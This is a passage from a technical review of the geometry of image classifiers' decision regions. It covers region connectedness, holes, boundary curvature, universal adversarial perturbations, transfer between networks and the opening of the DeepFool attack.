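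For ReLU networks, ExactLine makes an exact check possible by finding every bend on a line. All the logits are affine between two neighbouring bends so, as in the argument about last-layer features, a class that has the highest logit at both bends has it everywhere between them. Checking the label at each bend would therefore prove, apart from rounding errors, that the label stays the same along the whole path and not only at the sampled points.

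The choice of pairs leaves a larger gap in the evidence. With no failures among 1,000 random pairs, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such pairs is below about 0.3%. For the 25 pairs of Gu and Borovykh, the limit is about 11%. If a separate part of a region held a share p of the images with its label, a random pair would be split between that part and the rest with probability 2p(1 − p). The 1,000-pair result is therefore consistent with separate parts that hold, on average over the classes, up to about 0.15% of the images. Tests between photographs cannot detect a separate part that contains no photographs. The perturbed noise images extend the search beyond photographs, but they too are a small sample of all possible images.

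The paths may also include invalid images. A mixture of two valid images is always valid, but the path search does not limit pixel values when it repairs a point, and Swaminathan and Akgün state that their points may leave the normal range. A region can be connected in the whole space but have separate parts within the range of valid pixel values. This is probably a minor problem with repairs of half a brightness step, since few values would leave the range, and only by very little.

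A more important limitation is that the points on these paths rarely look like photographs. The midpoint between two puma photographs resembles a double exposure, and the midpoint between a puma photograph and perturbed noise resembles a puma behind static. The experiments do not test whether a network's puma region remains connected when every point on the path must be a realistic picture. An attacker does not need realistic pictures along the way, because a search can pass through any input as long as the final image looks right.

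## Why are the regions connected, and do they have holes?

In trained networks, researchers have found a path between every pair of same-label inputs they tested, but this does not explain why the paths exist. The reason could be how the networks are built, the number of input dimensions, or the effects of training. The evidence consists of theorems about narrow networks, a conjecture about untrained networks, and correlations among trained networks.

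### Networks too narrow to split a region

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein proved in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* that every classification region of a network is connected if its hidden layers (all the layers before the final logits) meet three conditions. The width of a layer is the number of values it computes.

- The first hidden layer is no wider than the input, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
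- The activation function is continuous, always increases, and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU qualifies, because it multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank, which means that the layer discards no more dimensions than its width requires.

The proof works backwards from the last hidden layer, where each class occupies a convex, and therefore connected, set of features. Undoing the activation function applies a continuous inverse to every value, which keeps the set connected. Undoing the weighted sums replaces each point with the flat set of all inputs that produce it, such as a line or a plane. Because the weight matrices have full rank and the layer widths are limited, every point has such a set. These sets are parallel and shift smoothly as the point moves, so together they form a connected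 set. Repeating the two steps for each layer leads back to a connected region in the input space.

The proof fails when a layer is wider than the one before it. The outputs of such a layer fill only a thin sheet in a larger space, and a connected set can cut through that sheet in several separate places. One of the paper's examples has two inputs and a leaky ReLU that halves negative numbers. The first hidden layer has a single unit,

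t = leaky(x₁ + x₂),

and the second has two units, leaky(t) and leaky(−t). The network chooses the first class when these two add up to more than 1. Their sum is always half the absolute value of t, so t must be above 2 or below −2. This happens when x₁ + x₂ is above 2 or below −4. The first class therefore has two separate parts, with a strip of the other class between them.

No layer in this network has more units than the input has dimensions, so the network meets the condition as the paper's abstract summarises it. The example shows that this condition is not enough. The layer widths must also never increase from one hidden layer to the next.

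Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein also trained networks with two inputs and one hidden layer on a task in which one class lay in separate patches. The boundary was close to a straight line with two hidden units, but the network learned a disconnected region with three, so one more hidden unit than inputs can be enough for a region to be disconnected.

### Common image networks are too wide for the theorem

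Full rank is a mild condition because noise in training makes an exact loss of rank very unlikely. The other two conditions exclude most image classifiers. An ordinary ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so it is not strictly increasing. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein give a ReLU network with two units in every layer that assigns (0, 0) and (0, 5) to the same class, although no path within that class's region connects them.

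The networks are also much too wide. A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions in the image, and every position counts towards the width. Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs*, report the widths of several ImageNet networks. The widest layer, which is the first in all three of these families, has at least 3 million values in VGG and 800,000 in GoogLeNet and ResNet, compared with 150,528 input values. Fawzi and colleagues reported connecting paths in networks from the same families, so those paths need another explanation.

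Where the theorem does apply, a network may have to connect inputs that have little in common. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein rotated a single handwritten 1 and trained a network to separate rotations of up to 5 degrees from rotations of 15 to 20 degrees, in either direction. The large rotations form two groups, one on each side of the small ones. But the network had 784 inputs, 784 hidden units and full-rank weight matrices, so both groups had to lie in one connected region.

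To find the connection, they perturbed a digit with a small rotation until the network gave it the other label. They then drew straight lines from this adversarial example to a digit in each of the two groups. They sampled about 10,000 points on each line, and the network kept the label with high confidence along both. They conclude that a network should be wide enough to keep such groups apart. Width can only be part of a remedy, because the ImageNet networks are wide enough and Fawzi and colleagues could still connect their adversarial examples to photographs.

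### Narrow networks cannot make islands

A related theorem does cover ReLU. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved that if no layer, including the output layer, is wider than the input, every connected part of every classification region is unbounded. The widths may go up and down from layer to layer, and the weight matrices need not have full rank.

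The conclusion is also weaker, because a region may still have several parts, though each part must extend to infinity. Enclosing a point in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 flat boundaries, and a narrow network has too few. In a plane, for example, two straight lines cannot enclose a point. Within the box of valid pixel values, each part of a region must therefore reach the edge of the box. Beise and colleagues give an example of a ReLU network with a region that is disconnected inside a square.

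They tested the limit by training ReLU networks to distinguish points on a sphere from points on a larger sphere around it, in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. A perfect classifier needs a bounded region around the inner sphere. They trained each design 100 times. No network only as wide as the input classified all the test points correctly, but some networks with one more unit per layer did.

The limit did not matter on real images, where networks much narrower than the input fitted every training image in MNIST and in two similar datasets of clothes and letters. These datasets apparently do not require a classifier to enclose one class inside another.

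### Could high dimension be enough?

Vrabel and colleagues suggest that connectedness comes mainly from the number of dimensions and already exists before training. They state this as a conjecture about networks with random weights. Take two random inputs for which such a network gives nearly the same output. According to the conjecture, they are joined by a path along which the output stays within a tolerance δ of a fixed value, with a probability of

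1 − O(e^(−cd)),

where d is the number of input dimensions and c is at most of order δ. The probability of failure would thus shrink exponentially as the dimension grows.

The argument comes from percolation theory, which began as a way to describe porous materials. Suppose we fill each cell of a large grid at random with probability p. If p is small, the filled cells form isolated clusters. Above a critical value of p, one giant cluster extends through the whole grid. This critical value is about 0.59 on a two-dimensional square grid. When the number of dimensions d is large, it is roughly proportional to 1/d, because each cell has so many neighbours.

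To apply this to a network, Vrabel and colleagues divide the input space into cubes so small that the output hardly changes within each. They label each cube with a narrow interval that contains its outputs. They then ask whether a chain of neighbouring cubes with the same label joins the two inputs. If the labels were independent, and each cube had a given label with probability p, this would be ordinary percolation.

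Let P be the probability that a cube with the right interval belongs to the giant cluster. It stays outside only if none of its neighbours connects it to the cluster. Counting d neighbours gives

1 − P = (1 − pP)^d ≈ e^(−pdP).

For p = 0.01, the only solution up to 100 dimensions is P = 0, so there is no giant cluster. P is about 94% at 300 dimensions and about 99.995% at 1,000, which is still fewer than the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture.

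The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the cubes are independent. A network gives similar outputs to nearby inputs, and the argument uses cubes small enough to ensure this. Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic, so they call the statement a conjecture and their argument a proof sketch. They expect correlations between neighbouring cubes to make connections more likely.

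That may be true for random networks, but it is not true in general. If we replace x₁ + x₂ in the two-input example above with the sum of 3,072 inputs, neighbouring cubes nearly always agree, yet the first class still has two separate parts. High dimension therefore cannot guarantee connectedness by itself. The example does not refute the conjecture, because someone chose that network's weights deliberately.

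Vrabel and colleagues illustrate the conjecture with one pair of noise images, which they optimised until an untrained ResNet-18 confidently gave both the same label. They then joined the images with four straight segments on which the loss stayed below 0.001. They could not repeat this on an untrained GoogLeNet because the search for confident inputs did not converge.

The conjecture also does not cover trained networks. Vrabel and colleagues speculate that training favours functions that change little between similar inputs. During training, they tracked the loss along straight lines between pairs of optimised inputs. The loss barriers fell at first and then levelled off, while the differences between pairs grew.

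### Counting regions on a slice

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, studied trained networks more systematically. They drew a straight line between two random training images, counted the stretches along it where the network's predicted label stayed the same, and averaged the count over 100 repetitions. They did this for three types of network trained on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

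Networks with fewer stretches generalised better. The correlation between the number of stretches and the generalisation gap (test error minus training error) was 0.98 for each type of network and 0.93 for all three together. On ImageNet, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.97 across nine types of network. When Li and colleagues counted separate patches on slices with two to five dimensions instead of stretches on a line, the correlations on CIFAR-10 were between 0.84 and 0.99.

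Higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower counts. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Li and colleagues derived an upper limit on the average count, proportional to

N / (r²η),

where N is the number of training examples, η is the learning rate, and no training input has a length below r. The argument has two steps. A unit can switch at most once along a line, and only if it is on at one of the two ends, so a network with few active units has few bends and few changes of label. Many active units also make the loss curve more sharply as the weights change, and Li and colleagues assume, based on earlier experiments, that this sharpness settles at a level proportional to 1/η. The limit explains the direction of the effect but not the size of the counts. It grows with the number of training images, of which CIFAR-10 has 50,000, while the measured averages are around three.

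The average number of stretches rises during training, from 1.13 before training to 3.14 after 20 passes through the data and 3.26 at the end, so by this measure training does not simplify the regions. An untrained network gives almost every input the same label, so its label rarely changes between two images. A trained network has to change its label at least once between images from different classes. If it labels all its training images correctly, random pairs from ten equally common classes must average at least 1.9 stretches. The trained networks therefore had about 1.4 more than this minimum.

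The correlation with generalisation also appeared late. It was −0.53 after 20 passes and reached 0.98 only after 100. Since the learning rate and batch size affect both quantities, the correlation does not show that a lower count causes better generalisation.

Patches that look separate on a slice may join outside it, so none of these numbers is a count of a region's separate parts in the full space. For example, if a horseshoe stands on its two ends, a horizontal cut halfway up shows two patches of metal, although the horseshoe is a single piece. The largest slices in this study had five dimensions out of 3,072, which leaves plenty of room for connections outside them. A slice can also miss a separate part of a region, which would make the count too low.

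On this evidence, training settings affect how direct the connections are, but we cannot tell if they also affect whether the connections exist.

### A connected region can have a hole

A flat ring is path-connected, because we can get from any point to any other by walking around it. But it is not simply connected, because a loop that goes once around the hole cannot shrink to a point without crossing the hole. For the same reason, if two routes between opposite points pass on different sides of the hole, we cannot slide one onto the other.

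In three dimensions, a loop can slip over a missing ball, but a missing rod of infinite length can trap it. A flat obstacle that traps loops must extend in all but two of the dimensions, so in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space it would have 3,070 dimensions. Swaminathan and Akgün note that such obstacles are possible in any space with at least two dimensions. High dimension alone therefore does not rule out holes, and neither do the paths found by earlier studies.

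A loop can shrink to a point within a region exactly when a surface inside the region can fill it, as a soap film fills a wire loop. Swaminathan and Akgün tried to build such surfaces for their loops, which each join four images with the same label, while keeping the loops fixed.

1. The method stretches one patch across the loop, in which every point is a mixture of the four images.
2. It checks the labels on a grid of points in the patch. If they are all correct, it accepts the patch.
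3. Otherwise, it divides the patch into four. If a new corner inside the loop has the wrong label, a small perturbation restores the right one.
4. It repeats the check on each smaller patch. Once a patch is at most half a brightness step across, as a root-mean-square average over the pixel values, correct labels at its four corners are enough.

If any patch still fails after 14 rounds of division, the loop counts as unresolved.

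The method filled all 6,000 loops in the six ImageNet classifiers. No loop needed more than 10 rounds. The average surface had about 4,500 patches for the transformer Swin-T and 24,000 for DenseNet-121.

On CIFAR-100, Swaminathan and Akgün compared two trained networks with two that had random weights. A random network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so there were no different regions to compare. They therefore subtracted each logit's average over the test images, which made the labels more varied.

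| CIFAR-100 networks | Loops filled | Share of the first patch with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2,000 of 2,000 | 82% |
| Random, with adjusted logits | 877 of 1,520 | 7% |

The median surface also needed about 7.5 times as many patches in the random networks. This fits the idea that training makes regions easier to fill, but adjusting the logits also changes the regions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. An unresolved loop does not prove there is a hole, since the search might have succeeded with more rounds. Each attempt began with a closed loop of same-label paths, so the regions of these untrained networks seem to be well connected even where the method could not fill the loop. This is consistent with the conjecture of Vrabel and colleagues.

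### How small a hole could the method detect?

Filling every loop is evidence that a region has no holes only if the method fails when there is one. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore built an artificial region with a known hole, a ring in two dimensions that extends without limit in the other 3,070. They varied the size of the hole and tried to fill a loop around it each time. The radius is in brightness steps, again as an average over the pixel values.

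| Radius of the hole | Result | Patches that still failed after 14 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | unresolved | 14,732 |
| 4 | unresolved | 1,456 |
| 1 | unresolved | 96 |
| 0.5 | unresolved | 24 |
| 0.25 | filled, hole missed | 0 |
| 0.1 | filled, hole missed | 0 |
| 0.05 | filled, hole missed | 0 |

A loop that did not go around the hole passed at once in every case. We would expect the change between 0.5 and 0.25 from the rule for small patches. A patch with correct corners on different sides of the hole must be about as wide as the hole. If the hole is at most half a step across, such a patch can pass without any check of its interior. Swaminathan and Akgün warn that the threshold is specific to this region and loop, and is not a general limit on what the method can detect.

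People can't see a change of half a brightness step, but some adversarial perturbations are smaller than that. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues changed networks' answers on some images by altering each pixel value by about a fifth of a step. The boundary can therefore have important features at a scale the method does not check.

A closer check of two of the Swin-T surfaces found a few such spots. Six of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all in patches that had been accepted because of their size. The perfect record also applies only to the standard threshold of half a step. With thresholds between an eighth of a step and a whole step, repairing a corner failed in 13 of 588 attempts.

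The choice of loops also limits the result. Swaminathan and Akgün tested one loop per label for each ImageNet classifier, usually through the first four suitable images, so they would have missed a hole elsewhere in the region. They claim only that their results are consistent with simply connected regions at the resolution they tested. To prove that even one loop can be filled, they would have to verify the label between the sampled points and make sure that neighbouring patches of different sizes meet without gaps.

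## What shape is the decision boundary near an image?

A connected region without holes can still have a boundary of almost any shape. Near an image, the boundary might be flat, bulge towards the image or curl around it. The shape affects how many directions lead across the boundary within a given distance, and whether a perturbation made for one image also works on others.

### How to measure a bend

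The shortest adversarial perturbation, r(x), meets the boundary at a right angle, so it gives the normal direction at that point. For any direction v tangent to the boundary there, the plane containing v and the normal cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature of this curve at that point is the normal curvature in direction v. A curve with curvature 1/R bends as fast as a circle of radius R, and a straight line has curvature zero.

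Let F be the logit of the label across the boundary minus the logit of the image's own label. F is then negative at the image, the reverse of the order in the two-pixel examples. Let H be the Hessian of F, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. If v has length 1, the normal curvature is

κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

We can derive the formula by taking a small step of length s along v. The gradient has no component in that direction, so F changes by only about ½s²·vᵀHv. To get back to the boundary, where F is zero, we move along the normal by that amount divided by ‖∇F‖. A circle of radius R departs from its tangent by about s²/(2R), and setting the two distances equal gives 1/R = vᵀHv/‖∇F‖.

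As an example, put the image at (0, 0) and let the boundary be the parabola x₂ = 1 − ½κx₁². Then

F(x) = x₂ − 1 + ½κx₁².

For κ up to 1, the nearest boundary point is (0, 1). The gradient there is (0, 1) and the only nonzero entry of the Hessian is κ, so the formula gives κ. If κ is 0.5, both arms of the parabola bend down around the image, and an attacker who moves sideways crosses the boundary after a distance of 2. If κ is zero or negative, a sideways move never reaches the boundary.

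Here, positive curvature therefore means that the boundary curls around the image, and negative curvature means that it bulges towards the image. The literature is less clear about the sign. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) describes positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward towards x", which could be read as a bulge. But the paper adds that the nearest boundary point can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the boundary. That limit, κ < 1 in the parabola, applies only to a boundary that curls around the image.

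The sign of the curvature also depends on which side of the boundary the image is on. In the two-pixel ReLU network, the boundary curves around a bright image but bulges towards a dark one.

At each smooth point, the boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 perpendicular principal directions, including the directions of greatest and least curvature. The curvatures in these directions, called the principal curvatures, are the eigenvalues of PHP/‖∇F‖ on the tangent directions, where P removes the part of a vector that lies along the normal. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 principal curvatures at each such point.

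The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero on every linear piece, so it doesn't measure how the decision boundary bends, which happens only at the creases between pieces. In the two-pixel network, the boundary turns by 35 degrees at one crease and 23 degrees at the other. Paiton and colleagues avoided the zero Hessian by training networks with ELUs, which replace the corner of a ReLU with a smooth curve. Another option is to compare the gradients at two nearby points, so that any creases between them count as curvature.

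### Mostly flat, with a few strong bends

Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for LeNet and NiN, two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 validation images, and averaged the results. Most of the curvatures were close to zero. A few directions had strong positive or negative curvature, but the negative curvature outweighed the positive, so on average the boundary bulges towards the image. They saw the same asymmetry in networks trained on ImageNet.

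Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary near images tends towards negative average curvature in ordinarily trained networks. It curved more between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images.

Paiton and colleagues question the formulas in earlier work. Fawzi and colleagues print the projection as P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which removes the normal part of a vector only if the gradient has length 1. Otherwise, ∇F∇Fᵀ must be divided by the gradient's squared length. Paiton and colleagues tested the formula on spheres, whose principal curvatures all equal 1 divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, the correct value is 0.1, and the formula's average error was about 150,000.

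A 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues includes the division, and Paiton and colleagues count it as wrong too. But the formula returns n values, while the boundary has only n − 1 curvatures. Its error in their test is always exactly what one extra curvature of zero would produce, and one extra zero hardly matters among thousands of curvatures.

The missing division is more serious because it can distort the eigenvalues, although κ(v) stays correct for any v along the boundary. Paiton and colleagues concede that earlier researchers may have computed the right values in practice. The negative average does not seem to depend on the error, since their own method also gives one.

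Curvature describes the boundary at a single point. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate how much boundary there is near the data. They find that convolutional networks with less boundary near the data classify more accurately.

### Different images share the curved directions

The boundary tends to curve strongly along some of the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions for 100 training images and extracted the directions that these had most in common. They then measured the curvature along these shared directions at boundary points near 1,000 unseen images. On average, the boundary was much more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. Many of the shared directions look like small patches of stripes.

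The first 200 shared directions span about 6.5% of the 3,072 input dimensions. LeNet was much more sensitive to noise inside this subspace than to noise perpendicular to it. Fawzi and colleagues also projected several kinds of vector onto the subspace and measured each projection's length as a fraction of the vector's full length.

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
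| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Small shift of the picture | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The figure for random noise matches chance, since √(200/3,072) is about 0.25. Adversarial perturbations have a much larger component in the subspace than chance would predict, but their larger component is still outside it. By Pythagoras, a perturbation of length 1 with a component of 0.64 inside the subspace has a component of 0.77 outside. Fawzi and colleagues describe the network as insensitive to the remaining directions, which is too strong.

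The last row may be the most informative. Real images differ from one another along these directions much less than chance would predict, yet the networks are unusually sensitive to changes along them. These deep networks show the same combination that makes a linear classifier fragile.

The curvature may not cause the fragility. Suppose a network's first step multiplies the input by a matrix A, so that F(x) = G(Ax). Then the gradient of F is Aᵀ∇G and its Hessian is AᵀH_G A, where H_G is the Hessian of G. If A makes changes in one direction ten times as large, the slope in that direction becomes ten times as large and the second derivative a hundred times as large. A direction that the network amplifies therefore tends to have both a steep slope and a strong bend, and the slope alone could explain why adversarial perturbations tend to lie along it.

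### Detecting an attack from the sign of the curvature

The asymmetry suggested a way to detect adversarial examples. If the boundary bulges towards an ordinary image, it curves around a point just on the other side, such as an adversarial example that has barely crossed it. The average curvature should therefore be negative for an ordinary image and positive for an adversarial one.

In the 2017 version of their work, Fawzi and colleagues report that the sign of the curvature separated original from perturbed images well on CIFAR-10. The sign was as expected for 97% of original images and 96% of perturbed ones with LeNet, and for 94% and 93% with NiN. The table of these figures reverses the signs, with positive curvature for original images. The text and the detection rule both contradict this, so the table's labels are probably a mistake or the result of subtracting the two logits in the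 opposite order.

Computing every principal curvature would take far too long for an ImageNet network, so the detector estimates the average.

1. It draws random directions and removes the part of each that lies along the gradient.
2. It computes the curvature in each direction. This requires only products of the Hessian with a vector, never the whole Hessian.
3. It averages the results over the directions and over all the other labels.
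4. If the average exceeds a threshold, it flags the image as adversarial and proposes the label with the highest curvature as the original one.

The detector uses the Hessian and gradient at the image itself instead of searching for the nearest boundary point. This works only if the image is close to the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the detector on adversarial examples from DeepFool, which barely cross the boundary. With the best threshold, it was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet. With a threshold of zero, it recovered the original label of 92% of the perturbed images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19. The method needs no training on adversarial examples.

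When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by 2 and by 5, their detector became less accurate. A longer perturbation moves the image deeper into the wrong region, where the curvature at the image may differ from that of the boundary it crossed. An attacker can therefore weaken the detector without knowing it exists, by using a larger perturbation than misclassification requires. Fawzi and colleagues suggest combining it with other detectors, which tend to have most trouble with very small perturbations. They did not test it against an attack designed to evade it, such as a search that also keeps the estimated curvature low, so its value as a defence is unknown.

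### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary?

Paiton and colleagues mapped the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They kept all perturbed images within the valid range of pixel values. They found 50 perpendicular directions for every image and stopped there only to save computation.

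The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. The reported accuracies for an ordinarily trained network mean that the following numbers of images out of 100 change label.

| L2 norm of the perturbation | First direction | Fifth direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 17 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 92 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even in the tenth direction, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.22 is enough to cross the decision boundary for most images. This is only slightly larger than changing every value by one brightness step. Paiton and colleagues report that the perturbations become noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction.

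To check the space between these directions, they also drew 100 random mixtures of the directions found so far in each subspace and searched for the boundary along each one. The distance to the boundary again grew smoothly with the number of dimensions, and fastest over the first few. In a minority of cases the boundary was much further away between two directions than along either of them. The averages may be somewhat too low because they leave out every mixture for which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. In some subspaces this removed more than half the mixtures.

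Finding 50 perpendicular directions that reach the boundary suggests that it curls around the image in some directions. If the boundary were a single flat surface, the first perturbation would lie along its normal, and no perpendicular direction would reach it. With ten labels, an image has at most nine other labels next to it, so nine flat boundaries could supply at most nine directions (if each search found the true minimum and the pixel limits did not interfere). The boundary could still be mostly flat and have negative average curvature, since 50 directions are less than 2% of the total.

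The count of 44 perpendicular directions on MNIST by Tramèr and colleagues has a different meaning. Their method treats the loss as linear and looks for perpendicular perturbations that all lean towards the gradient. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r. Then k perpendicular perturbations can each have 1/√k of their length along the normal, so each must have length r√k to cross the boundary. A length limit of ε therefore allows

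k = (ε/r)²

directions. Tramèr and colleagues allowed a length of up to 5, and a flat boundary at a distance of 0.75 would already give 44. A high count of this kind shows that the limit is several times the distance to the boundary, but it reveals nothing about curvature.

Paiton and colleagues found another problem with that count. Tramèr and colleagues set pixel values outside the valid range back to the nearest valid value, which changes the angles between perturbations. In a check on 100 MNIST images, no pair of perturbations was still exactly perpendicular. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the subspaces are ill-defined. This may go too far, because vectors at other angles can still span as many dimensions, but the exact counts are now doubtful. Their own search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of MNIST images. Finding directions was harder on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, probably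 because most MNIST pixels are already close to the limits of the valid range.

On CIFAR-10, these measurements are strong evidence against the idea that an attack must hit an isolated pocket. An attacker can mix dozens of directions and often still find the boundary nearby. Random noise rarely finds it because only about 13% of the length of a random step lies in a given 50-dimensional subspace of 3,072 dimensions. However, searching for the boundary along a line shows where the label changes but not how far the wrong label continues, so a wide but thin layer of adversarial examples would give the same distances. The long stretches of wrong labels that Goodfellow and colleagues plotted for a digit make such a layer less likely, as do the paths between adversarial examples and photographs.

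### One perturbation for many images

If different images share the directions that lead to the boundary, a single perturbation might work on many of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that adding one fixed vector, called a universal perturbation, can change the label of most images.

Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a set of training images. If adding v to an image doesn't change the network's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra perturbation that does and adds it to v. If v then exceeds the size limit, the algorithm shrinks it back to the limit. It repeats this until v changes the labels of enough images.

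They used 10,000 training images from ImageNet and limited the change in each pixel value to 10 brightness steps out of 255. They then added the perturbation to 50,000 validation images that the algorithm had not used. It changed the predicted labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of them, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images still changed more than 30% of the labels, although 500 images are too few to include one from each of the 1,000 classes.

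A network has many universal perturbations. Shuffling the training images produced new perturbations that were almost perpendicular to each other. Most of the altered images ended up with one of a few dominant labels, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels have especially large regions.

A year later, they offered two geometric explanations in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). One assumes the boundary is locally flat. Suppose every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, and the normals to the boundary near different images lie in an m-dimensional subspace. A random vector in this subspace typically has about 1/√m of its length along any one normal. A vector with length of order √m can therefore move most images across the boundary, whereas random noise in the whole n-dimensional space needs a length of order √n.

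For a linear classifier with ten labels, m is 9, because the normals are differences between ten weight vectors. The proven bound is looser than √m times the distance to the boundary. It is about 25 times that distance if the perturbation has to work on 80% of images, and some of those images may need −v instead of v. For example, with two labels and one flat boundary, a single vector can push only one of the two classes across.

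Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, because the normals of deep networks spread over more dimensions than there are labels. Their second explanation uses curvature. In the parabola example with positive curvature, a move to the left or right crosses the boundary after a distance of √(2/κ). If the boundary curves around many images in the same directions, one vector along those directions can move all of them across it, and no image needs the opposite vector.

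They proved a version of this for a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary has a curvature of at least κ in most directions, for almost every image. A universal perturbation then exists with a length of approximately

1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

times the distance to the boundary. The second term matches the sideways move, apart from a constant factor. The first allows for the possibility that the vector also leans slightly away from the boundary. With κ = 0.1 and m = 100, the total is about 4. The proof also yields a method, since random vectors from the subspace should work as universal perturbations, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that they do so remarkably well for deep networks.

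The negative average curvature near images does not contradict this, because the theorem needs positive curvature only in some shared directions. Both theorems give sufficient conditions, and a network may meet both to some degree. The 2016 algorithm adds up the shortest steps for individual images, so shared normals probably contribute to its success. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, however, write that large curvature, not flatness, makes networks vulnerable to universal perturbations. An attack on a single image does not need this curvature, because it can follow that image's own normal.

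### Perturbations that fool other networks

Adversarial examples often transfer, which means that an example made against one network also fools another. If both networks' boundaries are locally flat, transfer depends on the angle θ between their normals. A perturbation along the first network's normal crosses the second boundary once its length exceeds the distance to that boundary divided by cos θ. Even at 80 degrees, when the normals are almost perpendicular, the perturbation only has to be about 6 times as long as the shortest one that crosses the second boundary. A random perturbation of a 224 by 224 picture has to be about 388 times as long as the shortest one. An attack can therefore transfer between networks that are not very similar, provided that the attacker can use a somewhat larger perturbation.

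Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested universal perturbations on networks other than the ones they were designed to attack. The table gives the share of validation images whose label changed.

| Network used to make the perturbation | Same network | Five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
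| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

The highest rates occur between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. But a perturbation made for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other networks, so an attacker could fool an unfamiliar network fairly often without querying it.

Tramèr and colleagues asked whether whole subspaces, not only single perturbations, transfer between models. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they found that a large percentage of the perpendicular directions that fooled one model also fooled another. Chance would not produce this overlap, because if two 44-dimensional subspaces of the 784-dimensional MNIST space were unrelated, projecting a vector from one onto the other would typically preserve only about 24% of its length.

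*PubDef* (2023) looks for a low-dimensional subspace in a larger collection of attacks, with 264 adversarial examples for each CIFAR-10 image, made against several groups of public models. If the perturbations lay in such a subspace, a few directions would account for most of their variation. The paper found some evidence of this when the source models were robustly trained, but the published plots cover only three images.

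Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that transfer happens because neural networks all resemble a linear classifier fit to the same data. Such a classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the data, so its adversarial directions are also similar. In one experiment, they used an ensemble that combined the predictions of twelve maxout networks, which differed only in the random choices made during training. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of adversarial digits made against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those made against just one member, so that member's quirks can explain very little of the attack's success.

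The linear account also predicts that different models will choose the same wrong label. In the 2014 comparison, the softmax classifier matched the maxout network's wrong label on 84.6% of the digits that both got wrong, and the RBF network matched it on 54.3%. As a share of all the adversarial digits that fooled the maxout network, the matches were 54.6% and 16.0%. Dividing these shares by the first pair implies that the attack transferred to the softmax classifier about 65% of the time and to the RBF network about 29%.

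The higher agreement with the softmax classifier supports the linear account. But 54.3% is far above the 11% that random choices among nine wrong digits would give, and the RBF network agreed with the softmax classifier at almost the same rate, 53.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network has a strong linear component. Alternatively, some digits may be easy for any model to confuse, or all three models may rely on the same features of the data.

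## How do search methods use this geometry?

An attacker who has a network's weights can compute its gradients, but one who uses the network through a website may see only the predicted label. Attacks for these two situations rely on different geometric facts. A gradient attack starts at the image and works if the gradient there points roughly towards a nearby part of the boundary. A hard-label attack usually starts at a distant input that already has a wrong label, and works if the attacker can follow the boundary from there towards the image.

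### DeepFool repeats the linear calculation

For a linear classifier with two labels, a single division gives the distance to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this calculation into an attack on deep networks. Let F be the gap between the two logits at the current point, and g the gradient of that gap. If the gradient stayed constant, a perturbation r would reach the boundary when

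F + g·r = 0.

The shortest such r lies along g, because any component perpendicular to g adds length without changing F. It is

r = −(F / ‖g‖²)·g,

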